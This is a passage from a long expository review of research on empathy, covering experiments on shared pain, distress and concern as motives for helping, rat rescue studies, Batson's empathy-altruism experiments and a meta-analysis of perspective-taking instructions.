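But someone who was only reasoning could make the same mistake. If the last few shocks had felt mild to you, you might conclude that the machine gives mild shocks and forget to allow for your pill. The naltrexone result doesn't rule this out because, as Rütgen and colleagues concede, the drug may have changed people's responses to the other person only by changing how much their own shocks hurt. They also left ten people out of the first analysis because the pill had not reduced their pain (and another eight because of technical problems). Dropping people who don't respond makes sense for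 studying the effects of pain relief, but it leaves a placebo group made up of people who respond well to suggestion.

Later experiments from the same laboratory have had mixed results. In one, the placebo also reduced people's responses to unpleasant touch, both their own and other people's, but blocking opioids did not restore them. So placebos seem to dull unpleasant feelings in general, and the opioid part of the effect looks more specific to pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) gave 45 people a placebo treatment for one hand. If people shared the sensory side of pain, they should have responded less to pictures of injuries to that hand in particular, but they did not. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022)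 compared 45 people on a placebo with 45 controls. They did not reproduce the group difference in empathy, although the placebo group helped less.

The most recent test avoids the problem of suggestion. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another. They told participants that both pills were meant to improve the scanner's signal, so participants had no reason to expect their pain to change. The shocks hurt somewhat less on naltrexone, even though it blocks the body's own painkillers and should have made them hurt more. The researchers can only speculate about why.

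However, the unpleasantness of seeing the other person's pain fell along with people's own pain, as the theory of shared processes predicts however the drug works. Ratings of how much pain the other person was in also fell, but not significantly, and the test of whether the drug affected them less than ratings of people's own pain was inconclusive. The sample is too small to conclude that the drug affects what people feel about another person's pain but not what they believe about it. A scanner fault made the brain data unusable.

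Braunstein and colleagues say that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. They cite a similar finding with acetaminophen (paracetamol), a real painkiller, but people who take it may also have expectations about it. For now, the causal evidence in humans is promising, but the effects are modest and don't always reappear.

### Cells in the rat's cingulate cortex

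Recordings from single cells can show whether the same neurons respond to another's pain and to one's own, unlike measurements of a brain region's total activity. Carrillo and colleagues implanted electrodes in the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 rats and had each watch another rat receive shocks to its feet. In separate sessions, they gave the watching rat a painful burst of heat from a laser or played a tone it had learned to fear through association with shocks.

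The researchers could follow 84 cells through all the sessions, and 59 of these fired more when the other rat got a shock than when the shock went to an empty grid beside it. Of those 59 cells, 25 also responded to the rat's own pain but not to the frightening tone, 11 responded to the tone but not to the pain, and only three responded to both. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the region merely signals that something important has happened, although the researchers acknowledge that the painful laser and the tone may have differed in how arousing they were.

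The cells also seem to encode both kinds of pain in a similar way. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from these cells could also estimate the strength of the laser on the rat's own body, with a correlation of 0.66 between its estimates and the true values. But a program trained on the rat's own pain could not estimate the other rat's shocks. This asymmetry arose because the cells that most clearly signaled the other rat's pain also carried information about the rat's own pain, while many cells that clearly signaled its own pain carried no information about the other rat's. This may help explain why studies of humans disagree. Krishnan and colleagues found that a pattern for felt pain did not track observed pain, while Zhou and colleagues found that a pattern for observed pain did track felt pain. Both results would make sense if observing pain uses a small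 part of a larger system, though Krishnan's pattern for observed pain should then have tracked pain from heat better than it did.

Carrillo and colleagues also silenced the region with a drug in six rats and gave eight others salt water. The drugged rats froze much less than the others when they saw another rat get a shock, but just as much when they heard the tone. So the region contributes to the reaction to another rat's shock but not to the reaction to the tone.

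It contributes to emotional contagion. A rat may freeze because another rat's squeals signal danger to itself, and the researchers say their experiment doesn't show that the watching rat knows whose pain it is. Rats also react strongly to another rat's shocks only if they have been shocked themselves. Carrillo and colleagues suspect that when a rat in pain hears itself squeak and jump, a connection forms that later lets another rat's squeak activate the same cells. If so, this is the kind of reuse that Preston and de Waal described, but the rat has to learn it.

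### Does your wince tell you that she is in pain?

In the experiments by Singer's team and by Rütgen and colleagues, people learned about the other person's pain from a signal on a screen. Simulation is supposed to be a way of finding out what someone feels, but the activity in their pain regions can't have been how they found out. They formed a belief about the other person's pain and then had a feeling, which is the order Hume described. In Rütgen's experiment the belief was false, because the other person wasn't in pain.

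Reusing their own pain system could still help people judge how bad another person's pain is. The Vienna participants knew that a red arrow meant a painful shock, and the placebo seemed to affect how painful they thought it was. This is the best evidence that people use their own pain system this way, but the participants might have given the same ratings by reasoning from their own mild shocks. The effect was also not significant when Braunstein and colleagues removed the expectation of relief.

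You might rely more on your own pain system when you have only a person's face to judge from. *Pharmacological fMRI provides evidence for opioidergic modulation* (2020) reports that naltrexone made people less sensitive to facial expressions of pain. Rütgen and colleagues mention patients who could not feel a particular kind of pleasant touch or accurately judge it for others. They also cite patients with damage to the anterior insula who showed less empathy for pain, but people with less empathy may still notice that someone is hurt. People born unable to feel pain are a harder test for any view that recognizing another's pain requires feeling pain yourself.

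Zaki and Ochsner describe an experiment that suggests people switch between methods of judging what others feel. If you see someone crying and know that he has just won an Olympic gold medal, his face and his situation suggest opposite emotions. People who relied more on expressions in such cases showed more activity in the regions that respond to one's own states, and less in the regions for reasoning about other minds. People who relied more on the situation showed the reverse.

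So people probably use part of their own pain system when they respond to another's pain, mostly the part that makes pain unpleasant. This may help them read a face or judge how much something hurts, but often they already know the person is in pain before this response can contribute. The overlap supports the claim that people really feel something on another's behalf, but it makes simulation less distinctive, because someone who inferred the other person's pain without simulating it could then have the same unpleasant response.

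## Does feeling another's distress lead to helping or to turning away?

If seeing your colleague's burn makes your own palm ache, you can stop the ache by helping her cool the burn or by going back to your desk. So you can't learn much about people's motives by watching them help unless you know what else they could have done.

Most laboratory experiments give participants little to do besides help. Participants lie in a scanner or sit at a screen while somebody apparently gets hurt, and they can change things only by paying, squeezing or pressing something. Batson made it easy for some of his participants to leave, but most brain researchers have studied the simpler question of whether people who feel more also help more.

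### Distress and concern as predictors

FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015), in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, gave each participant £20 to use over twenty rounds. In each round, participants chose how much of £1 to keep. The more they kept, the stronger the electric shock to a second person, whom they had already met. They then watched that person's reaction on what they thought was a live video feed. At the end, they pressed a button that multiplied their remaining money by up to ten. They could leave at any point and still receive their hourly pay.

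The average participant kept £12.71. People who described themselves on a questionnaire as prone to sympathy gave up more money (a correlation of 0.53), while being prone to personal distress made little difference (0.16). But with only 17 participants, the experiment can't reliably show that one trait matters more than the other. During the task, though, the more distressed people said they were after seeing one shock, the milder the shock they chose next. Guilt at having chosen the shock themselves may not explain this, since how guilty people said they had felt did not predict how much they gave up.

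Distress also predicts giving to charity. In an online study, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Compassion Meditation on a Psychological Model of Charitable Donation*, showed people short biographies and photographs of strangers in need and let them donate part of a dollar. People gave more when they felt more tenderness or more distress, and each feeling predicted giving even after the researchers controlled for the other. They also gave more when they thought the recipient was blameless and when they thought the money would do some good.

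These results come from 200 people who gave at least once. Another 69 never gave anything, though many of them seem to have reported feelings strong enough to make other people donate. Ashar and colleagues suspect they had simply decided not to give, perhaps because they were short of money or distrusted charities.

In *Empathic Care and Distress* (Ashar, 2017), 66 people listened to true stories of suffering while researchers recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained one pattern of brain activity to predict how much warmth people felt and another to predict how much distress. When tested on people whose data had not been used in training, each pattern's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the feelings people reported. Warmth went more with activity in regions involved in reward, and distress more with regions involved in movement and bodily sensation. Both patterns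 predicted how much money people later gave, which Medical Xpress (2017) reports came out of their payment for taking part.

The view that concern makes people help and distress makes them leave is too simple. Part of the problem is that the 2016 questions about "personal distress" asked whether people felt upset about a stranger's situation, and people can feel that without wanting to escape their own discomfort. The participants had also already read or heard the story by the time they could give. If they had known what was coming, distress might well have made some of them close the page earlier.

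Weisz and Cikara, in *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, review many more studies and find that empathic concern predicts helping reliably, while sharing another's feelings predicts it only sometimes. One explanation they discuss, close to Hume's, is that people help most when their distress is moderate. They also cite evidence for Eisenberg's view that helping depends on how well people control the feeling. If so, two people could feel another's pain equally strongly, and one could help while the other turns away.

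### What happens if you change the feeling?

Upbringing may lead people both to feel a lot for others and to give a lot to them, so some researchers have tried changing the feeling.

The Vienna laboratory's fake painkiller is one way to do that. When Hartmann and colleagues tested its effect on helping, each participant made 75 choices about a second person, again an accomplice who got no real shocks. The participant could rest, and the other person would supposedly get six very painful shocks, or squeeze a handgrip at 30 to 70 per cent of their full strength to spare the other person between one and five of them.

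People on the placebo chose to help less often than the controls only when a squeeze would spare just one shock out of six, although the researchers had predicted that they would be less willing to help in general. When they did help, they squeezed very slightly less hard. They tried about as hard as everyone else when squeezing to win money for themselves, so the pill doesn't seem to have made them lazy, though the researchers measured this on only one trial.

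Hartmann and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people feel obliged to help when they can spare somebody five painful shocks, and that sharing that person's feelings slightly less makes no difference. If so, shared feeling had some influence on helping when the stakes were low, but something more like a sense of duty led people to help when the stakes were high.

The ratings are more direct evidence on whether feeling or belief moves people to help. Across both groups, participants who found the other person's shocks more unpleasant to witness helped somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.22). How painful they thought the shocks were for the other person was unrelated to helping (0.01). This is what you would expect if people needed to feel something before they helped, and believing the other person was in pain wasn't enough. But the experimenters had told everyone that the shocks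 were very painful, so participants had little reason to rate the pain differently. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they looked at.

On average, the placebo didn't make the other person's pain less unpleasant to participants, so it is also unclear how it could have reduced helping that way. Hartmann and colleagues address this by looking at individuals. Participants whose own shocks hurt less also found the other person's shocks less unpleasant, and those who found them less unpleasant helped less. Looking for this pattern is reasonable, but people who generally give low ratings would produce the first correlation even without a painkiller.

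Gallo, Paracampo and colleagues (2018), in *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour*, interfered directly with the brains of participants, who watched videos of a person in pain. In some videos, a belt struck the person's hand, and participants could see only how the hand reacted. In others, the person got an electric shock to the hand, and participants judged the pain from the face. Participants received €6 each time, and each euro they gave up reduced the intensity of the next blow or shock by one point. They gave up a little over €2 on average, and more when the person seemed to be in more pain.

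The researchers then applied magnetic pulses to the part of the somatosensory cortex that registers sensations from the hand. They tested 18 people and analysed 15, excluding three who doubted the cover story. With the pulses, participants gave as much money as before, but they matched it less well to the other person's pain. The slope relating donation to pain fell from 0.54 to 0.45 in the belt videos but didn't change in the face videos.

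So the participants were just as generous, but a bit less accurate. Gallo and colleagues think the region helps turn the sight of a jerking hand into an estimate of how much it hurts, and that the response depends on another part of the brain. In another experiment, they applied a weak current that they expected to boost activity in the same region, and people's ratings of the pain in the belt videos became slightly more accurate.

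If this holds up, it is good evidence that people use their own bodily machinery to find out what others feel, which is the claim simulation theorists care about most. It is much weaker evidence that doing so makes them want to help. The anterior insula and the cingulate cortex are the obvious places to look for that motive, but they lie too deep in the brain for ordinary magnetic stimulation to reach selectively. The evidence is also thin, since the group had only 15 people and the crucial difference between the belt and face videos only just reached statistical significance.

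Neither experiment shows that participants wanted the other person to be all right. Gallo's participants had to watch the next blow, so paying also made what they saw less unpleasant.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Fewer than 350 Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger. These donors are an unusually good test of the idea that people help others to relieve their own distress, because they could easily have done nothing. Most people never see a stranger on dialysis, and they can avoid any discomfort at the thought by thinking about something else.

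O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, scanned 29 of these kidney donors and 28 similar people who had not donated. Each participant watched a stranger wait for and then get a painful squeeze on the thumbnail, watched again after being asked to imagine how she was feeling, and then went through it themselves. The researchers tested whether a pattern of brain activity trained on a participant's own pain or fear could also detect their response to the stranger's, and the reverse.

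It worked better in the donors. Their responses to their own pain and the stranger's were more alike in the right anterior insula, part of the cingulate cortex and a region involved in preparing movements. Their responses to the fear before the pain were more alike in the left anterior insula. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* had earlier found more overlap in the donors' insula too, but it analyzed largely the same scans, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

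Donors and controls gave almost identical ratings of how much pain the stranger was in. Judging by these ratings, the donors didn't know more about her pain than the controls did, but they responded to it more as they would to their own. The argument from simulation to caring predicts this kind of difference.

However, the researchers scanned the donors after they had donated, so nobody knows whether they responded this way before. The donors may also have paid more attention to the stranger, which could by itself have made the anterior insula respond more. This explanation has some support, because the difference between the groups disappeared for pain once the controls had heard the instruction to imagine her feelings, though the donors still responded more similarly to their own and her fear. Apparently, most people can respond to a stranger's pain much as a kidney donor does when they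 are asked to imagine what the stranger feels.

### Choosing not to feel it

Given the choice, many people would rather not share another person's distress. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues had participants choose between two decks of cards on a screen, forty times. Every card led to a photograph of a child refugee. With one deck, participants had to try to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about it, while with the other they only had to write a sentence about the child's age and sex. Both tasks took at least ten seconds, and participants didn't expect to have to help afterwards.

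Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose between two decks of cards and tended to avoid the one that asked them to share feelings. They avoided it even when both decks asked for three words describing an emotion and differed only in whether participants had to feel it too. Participants rated sharing feelings as harder and more unpleasant, and thought they were worse at it. When the researchers made people more confident that they were good at it, the avoidance went away.

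Cameron and colleagues conclude that the mental effort of sharing feelings puts people off, over and above the sadness. The evidence that people avoid sharing feelings seems stronger than the evidence for why they do. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026) used the same task with patients and healthy volunteers. The 24 healthy volunteers found sharing feelings harder, but those who found it hardest were no more likely to avoid it. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) reports no relation between choices and ratings of effort, unpleasantness or success. Both studies had samples small enough to miss a modest relation.

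People avoid more than shared pain. In *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, Bohn describes later work by Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht in which people also avoided the mental work of compassion. So concern may be a better motive than distress once people feel it, but they don't necessarily seek it out.

This kind of turning away is easy to miss in experiments on helping because it happens before the person feels any distress. Someone who crosses the road before reaching a charity collector, for example, has no distress to relieve. If people can choose whether to simulate another person's state, the effect of simulation on them will depend partly on whether they already wanted to be affected.

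### Practising distress and practising compassion

If people can turn sharing and concern up or down, they may be able to practise them separately. Klimecki-Lenz (2014), who also publishes as Klimecki, tested this with Tania Singer, whose team had run the experiment on couples and shocks, in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*. One group of women trained for a day in sharing other people's suffering and practised at home. Later they trained for a day in compassion, which means cultivating warmth and goodwill towards the person who suffers. A second group trained their memory instead. Both groups watched videos of people in distress.

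After practising shared feeling, the women felt worse when they watched the videos, and their anterior insula and cingulate cortex responded more. After the compassion training, the extra bad feeling went away and they reported more positive feelings, although the people in the videos were suffering just as much. Activity now increased in a non-overlapping set of regions, including some that respond to reward.

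This is probably the clearest demonstration that feeling someone's pain and feeling warmly towards them can move in opposite directions in the same person. It fits badly with the idea that concern is just shared pain that has grown strong enough. But the women had practised sharing pain first, so their compassion may still have depended on it. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, the trained group had only 25 women and the memory group 28, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Compassion training always came second, so some of its effect might come from getting a second course of any training that tells people how to cope. The amount the women practised made no difference to the results.

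Ashar and colleagues tested whether compassion training changes what people do. They randomly assigned 57 people to one of three four-week programmes. One group did compassion meditation with a smartphone app. Another used a placebo nasal spray that they believed contained a hormone that increases compassion. The third listened to biographies of suffering people without meditating on them. The meditators' donations rose relative to those of the other two groups.

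Part of that gap opened because the people who only listened to the biographies became less responsive. Hearing about suffering day after day, with nothing to do about it, seems to have reduced their sympathy. Weisz and Cikara describe a related result, in which people who thought about how they could help felt less bad and more good, and then behaved more altruistically. Distress may lead to helping more readily when people can think of something to do.

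### Rats that open doors

Experiments with rats offer another way to test whether catching another's distress can lead an animal to help, without relying on questionnaires or on subjects who may want to impress the experimenter. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut inside a narrow transparent tube that only the free rat could open. Over a couple of weeks of daily sessions, most of the free rats learned to open the door without any training, and they rarely opened a tube that was empty or held a toy rat.

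The free rat may have opened the door only because it wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal's team tried to rule this out by having the trapped rat's tube open into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening the door. But those rats had already learned that opening it brought them a companion. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues used the separate compartment from the start, and their rats showed little sign of learning to free the other rat until they could join it.

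Other experiments suggest that company is not the whole explanation. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) describes one by Sato and colleagues, in which rats quickly learned to open a door to let a cagemate out of a pool of water. They did not open it when the cagemate wasn't in distress, although it should have been at least as good company then. In 2020, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel reported that rats would also learn to release a cagemate from water when the two could not meet afterwards. Silberberg was probably right that contact makes the behaviour easier to learn, but rats seem to respond to the distress as well.

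The best evidence that the free rat's own feelings affect whether it helps comes from a 2016 study in which Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave free rats midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug. The rats became less likely to open the tube for a trapped cagemate. They still opened a tube that held chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too sleepy or clumsy to open the door. The 2025 chapter concludes from this that a rat needs some vicarious distress to help.

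Ben-Ami Bartal's team also measured how much of the stress hormone corticosterone the rats produced when they met a trapped cagemate. The rats with the largest responses helped least, and those with the smallest helped most reliably. Together with the drug result, this closely resembles the middle level of distress that Weisz and Cikara discuss in people, though hormone levels and sedatives are both rough ways to study what a rat feels.

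In 2020, Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues in Amsterdam let rats choose between two levers that both delivered food. Once a rat had come to prefer one lever, pressing it also gave a shock to the rat next door. Many of the rats, but far from all, began to use the other lever more. The researchers then used a drug to silence the cingulate cortex, where Carrillo and colleagues had found cells that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. With this region silenced, the rats stopped avoiding the harmful lever. Even without the drug, rats stopped avoiding it when it gave three pellets and the harmless lever gave only one.

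So a rat will give up a little to prevent another rat's pain, and this depends on a brain region involved in catching another's pain. This is better evidence that feeling leads to action than anything in the human brain studies, but it doesn't show that the rat wants its neighbour to be well. The paper's title, *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, makes no such claim. A negative reinforcer is something an animal will work to stop, such as a loud noise, and a neighbour's squealing could be one too.

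Consoling is harder to explain as an attempt to get away from a noise. The 2025 chapter describes work on prairie voles, which groom and lick a stressed cagemate. The groomer's own anxiety and stress hormones rise to match the cagemate's. Voles console those they know but not strangers, and they stop when researchers block the hormone oxytocin in the cingulate cortex. A vole that only wanted relief could keep its distance from the stressed cagemate, but it approaches instead. Grooming may also calm the groomer, though, so relief could still be the motive.

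In 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California reported that when a mouse came across a familiar mouse unconscious from an anaesthetic, it groomed the other mouse, bit at its mouth and pulled its tongue out. This opened the airway and helped the unconscious mouse come round sooner. Oxytocin was also involved. An unconscious mouse doesn't squeal or struggle, so the helper is very unlikely to have caught distress from it, but the helper may have been alarmed to find a cagemate that didn't move.

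## Does imagining another person's perspective make people more helpful?

Kidney donors respond to a stranger's pain much as they do to their own, and other people come closer to this when asked to imagine what the stranger is feeling. Psychologists have been giving such instructions since 1969, when Ezra Stotland became the first to try to produce empathy with them, as McCullough recounts in *Empathy*. Stotland's participants watched a man put his hand into a machine that supposedly heated it until it hurt. Stotland told some of them to imagine how the man felt, some to imagine how they would feel in his place, and the rest just to watch his movements. Both imagining groups reacted more strongly than the group that only watched.

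Batson made these instructions the standard way to produce empathic concern in the laboratory. His participants usually listen to what they think is a pilot radio programme about somebody in trouble. Imagine-other instructions ask them to imagine how that person feels about what has happened. Imagine-self instructions ask them to imagine how they would feel if it had happened to them. Remain-objective instructions ask them to stay detached and not "get caught up in imagining what this person has been through".

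Imagine-self instructions ask people to imagine how they would react in someone else's situation, which is close to asking them to simulate that person. If simulating others leads to caring about them, these instructions should make people care more, and therefore help more.

### Carol's lecture notes

Miho Toi and Batson published the best-known of these experiments, which *Empathy altruism* outlines, in 1982. They played 84 women a recorded interview with Carol, who was taking the same introductory psychology course but had broken both legs in a car accident and missed a month of lectures. Half the women tried to imagine how Carol felt, and half concentrated on the information in the interview. Each then got a letter asking her to go through her lecture notes with Carol.

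A woman who agreed to help Carol would also relieve any discomfort she felt from the interview, so her agreeing doesn't show which of the two she ultimately wanted. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, compare this to one equation with two unknowns. In their example, Suzie suddenly becomes attentive to Frank, a well-off colleague, and he wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she invites John instead. To find out what someone ultimately wants, you have to let them get one thing without the other and see what they do.

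Toi and Batson did this by varying how easily the women could avoid Carol. Half heard that Carol would be back in their discussion class the following week, so anyone who refused to help would keep seeing her. The other half heard that she would be studying at home, so if they only wanted to stop feeling bad, they could refuse and think about something else.

Of the women who had listened objectively, 76 per cent offered to help when they expected to see Carol in class, but only 33 per cent did when she would be at home. Of those who had imagined her feelings, the figures were 81 and 71 per cent. Being able to avoid Carol therefore made a big difference to whether the objective listeners offered help and little difference to whether the others did, as you would expect if imagining Carol's feelings made the women want *her* to be better off.

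However, you can still remember Carol when she isn't there. Someone who had vividly imagined her lying at home with her legs in plaster might expect to feel bad about her all week, and might help her to avoid that. In 2009, Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this objection by leading some students to expect that they would soon forget the broadcast they had heard, and others to expect that they would remember it. Students who had imagined the person's feelings helped more even when they expected to forget her.

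### Elaine's electric shocks

Helping Carol took a few hours, but in an experiment that Batson's group published in 1981, helping meant getting electric shocks. Forty-four women each watched another student, Elaine, over what seemed to be closed-circuit television. Elaine was supposed to do ten rounds of a memory task while getting shocks at random, but she reacted badly from the start. She explained that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

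Some observers had agreed to watch only the first two rounds, so they could leave if they refused to help. Others would have to watch all ten. This time the experimenters varied concern with a questionnaire rather than imagining instructions. Each observer saw answers, supposedly Elaine's, that showed values and interests either very similar to their own or very different.

According to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*, when leaving was easy, two of the eleven women who thought Elaine was unlike them (18 per cent) took her place, compared with ten of the eleven who thought she was like them (91 per cent). When the women had to stay and watch, seven of the eleven who thought she was unlike them took her place, compared with nine of the eleven who thought she was like them.

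These striking numbers come from tiny groups, and they count only against the idea that people help to escape their own distress. That is one of three self-interested explanations described in In-Mind's *Altruism*. People may also help to avoid punishment, including guilt and other people's disapproval, or to gain rewards, including feeling pleased with themselves. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981) proposed in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation* that any account of why people who feel for a victim go on to help should include the prospect of being judged by others. Batson's group spent much of the next decade testing such motives, including disapproval, guilt, sadness and the wish to share in the victim's relief, and concluded that none explained the results.

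### Are you helping her, or the part of you that you see in her?

Robert Cialdini had defended one of the self-interested explanations, but conceded in the 1980s that Batson had produced credible evidence of selflessness. He raised a new objection in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), where he, Brown and colleagues argued that when you take another person's perspective or feel close to her, you come to see more of yourself in her, a feeling they called "oneness". If so, helping her is partly a way of helping yourself. If she stubs her toe, yours won't hurt, but you may be upset that someone who is in some sense part of you has been hurt.

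They also objected that ruling out selfish motives one at a time proves little, because sadness might explain helping in one experiment and guilt in another. So they measured several motives at once. In their first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students chose one of seven levels of help, which ranged from nothing to letting the person move in rent-free, with options such as driving them around to look at flats in between. They also rated their concern, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to choose which of seven pairs of circles, each overlapping to a different degree, represented the relationship, and to rate how much they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and the other person.

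Students who felt more concern offered more help (a correlation of 0.45), but oneness predicted help much better (0.76). Once Cialdini and colleagues took oneness into account, concern no longer predicted help. Oneness explained 30 per cent of the variation in helping that nothing else explained, and concern explained less than half a per cent. They found the same pattern in 74 students who imagined that the person had died and left two children, and in another 263 who imagined one of three needs, the smallest of which was help making a phone call.

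The averages from the eviction study suggest why concern predicted helping so poorly. On a seven-point scale, students felt about as much concern for an acquaintance (4.4) as for a good friend (4.2) or a relative (4.5), but they offered the friend and the relative far more help. Concern can't explain that difference, but that doesn't mean oneness does. You might let your sister move in because she would do the same for you, because your parents would be angry if you didn't, or because you trust her not to steal from you. People who call themselves and their sister "we" tend to have all of these reasons too. The students also only said what they would do, and the study didn't ask them to imagine how the evicted person felt.

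Batson and his colleagues replied in the same year with experiments that used the usual instructions and separately varied whether the person in need belonged to the listener's own group. Listeners who had imagined the person's feelings offered more help whether or not she belonged to their group, and measures of merging did not explain the increase. Cialdini and his colleagues argued in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that Batson had not validly measured the selfish alternatives, and that concern by itself leads at best to superficial help.

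The philosopher Joshua May thinks the merging explanation fails on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments found. It is hard to say what the helper is supposed to believe. If the women in the 1981 experiment had thought they were Elaine, they would have had no reason to change places with her, since the shocks would hurt them either way. If they only thought that Elaine had a lot in common with them, they still wanted to spare *her* pain, which is altruistic rather than selfish, though perhaps in a narrow and rather vain way.

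A later experiment suggests that people don't need to see themselves in someone to feel concern for them. Batson thinks that concern for strangers is an extension of parental care, so we should feel most for those who resemble our children rather than ourselves. In 2005, he and his colleagues had women at the University of Kansas read an article in which a student volunteer described looking after somebody with an injury. The patient was a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. The women felt more concern for the child, the dog and the puppy than for the student, who was by far the most like them. They presumably felt concern for the puppy without thinking of it and themselves as "we".

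### What do people feel when nobody tells them to imagine anything?

Nearly all of this work compares people who imagined someone's feelings with people who tried to stay objective. A gap between the two groups could mean that imagining increases concern, that trying to be objective reduces it, or both. Finding out which requires another group that hears about the person without any instructions, and for decades few studies included one.

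McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, collected every experiment they could find that compared at least two of these conditions and asked participants how much concern they felt. They found 177 comparisons in 85 papers, including many unpublished ones. Stotland's study is missing because they could not get the numbers they needed from it. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the usual spread in people's ratings. The last column gives the lowest and highest figures from nine ways of estimating each difference, most of which correct for the tendency of journals and researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished.

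| Comparison | Number of results | Average difference in concern | Range over nine estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other above remain-objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.05 to 0.68 |
| Imagine-self above remain-objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.65 |
| No instructions above remain-objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Imagine-other above imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.12 |
| Imagine-other above no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

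People told to imagine the victim's feelings were barely more concerned than people given no instructions, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People told to stay objective felt clearly less concern. Only three experiments compared imagine-self instructions with no instructions, too few to average, and the differences were 0.08, 0.06 and −0.21. So instructions to imagine seem to have very little effect, and most of the difference between the imagining and objective groups seems to come from the instruction to stay detached, which reduces concern.

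The corrections for bias matter most for the comparison that researchers have used most, imagine-other against remain-objective. Of the 107 results for this comparison, 90 were statistically significant, although only 43 came from studies large enough to have had a good chance of detecting the effect. With so many small studies, fewer results should have been significant. One correction uses the tendency of small studies to report bigger effects to estimate what an enormous study would find, and the result is almost zero (0.05). Other methods barely change the original figure, but they assume that researchers withhold studies in which the difference in concern is not significant. That assumption is doubtful because most of these experiments measured the difference only to check that the instructions had worked.

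McAuliffe and colleagues infer from the other comparisons that imagining produces more concern than staying objective. Imagining produces about as much concern as having no instructions, which in turn produces about half a standard deviation more than staying objective. The inference seems right, but it leaves open whether imagining adds a little compared with no instructions. None of the 18 studies behind the last row was large enough to detect a small benefit reliably, and the data are compatible with a benefit of up to 0.17.

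They had also run a large online experiment, which first appeared in 2017 under the title *Digital Altruists*. They registered their plans in advance and divided about 650 people among all four conditions. People given no instructions rated their concern at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, and those who tried to be objective rated theirs at 5.1. Neither kind of imagining clearly raised concern above that of the group with no instructions, and the researchers concluded that the scale's upper limit did not explain this.

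The experiment also tested Batson's hypothesis against its rivals by having participants write to the person in need. Those who felt more empathic concern wrote better supportive messages, and neither personal distress nor seeing oneself in the other person explained this. The result supports Batson over Cialdini, although writing a kind message is a much smaller sacrifice than offering a spare room, and Cialdini's side had always accepted that concern might lead to small acts of help.

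If uninstructed listeners feel about as much concern as those who imagine Carol's perspective, most of them would probably have offered to help her, and the surprising group is the one in which only 33 per cent did when she was at home. Toi and Batson may therefore have shown more about what reduces helping than about what increases it. This doesn't weaken Batson's argument, which needs two groups that differ in concern, regardless of which is normal.

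It does make the instructions less promising as a way to improve people. But McAuliffe and colleagues warn that almost all the experiments presented Western students with a single victim who clearly deserved help. Imagining a victim's perspective might have more effect when the victim is someone the listener would normally ignore, and a few studies suggest that it has more effect on listeners who are not very agreeable.

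Some evidence points the other way. Jauniaux, Tessier and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions*, showed 54 people short films of others in happy, unhappy and neutral situations. Participants reported more empathy when told to put themselves in a character's place and feel her emotions than when they simply watched. But they always did the simple watching first, and someone who has just read "I feel the emotions of this person" knows that the experimenter is hoping for a higher empathy rating.

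Greater concern also doesn't always lead people to do more. In *Empathy and Prosocial Learning*, 1,188 people across three experiments learned by trial and error which choices would benefit a real person in need. Trying to change how much empathy they felt had no effect on how well they learned. The experiments also did not reproduce an earlier study's finding that people who habitually imagine what others are feeling learn faster on someone else's behalf.

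### Imagining the help, or living the problem

In 2014, Brendan Gaesser and Daniel Schacter asked people to read about somebody in an everyday difficulty and then picture a particular scene in which they helped that person. Afterwards, these participants were more willing to help than people who had done other tasks. Remembering a time when they had helped somebody also made people more willing. The more vividly they pictured the scene, the more willing they were, and stronger emotion or more perspective-taking did not seem to account for this. Picturing themselves lending a stranger their phone, for example, may make it easier for people to believe that they would do it. If so, they are mostly simulating their own future behaviour rather than the other person's mind. The experiments also measured intentions to help, which people do not always act on.

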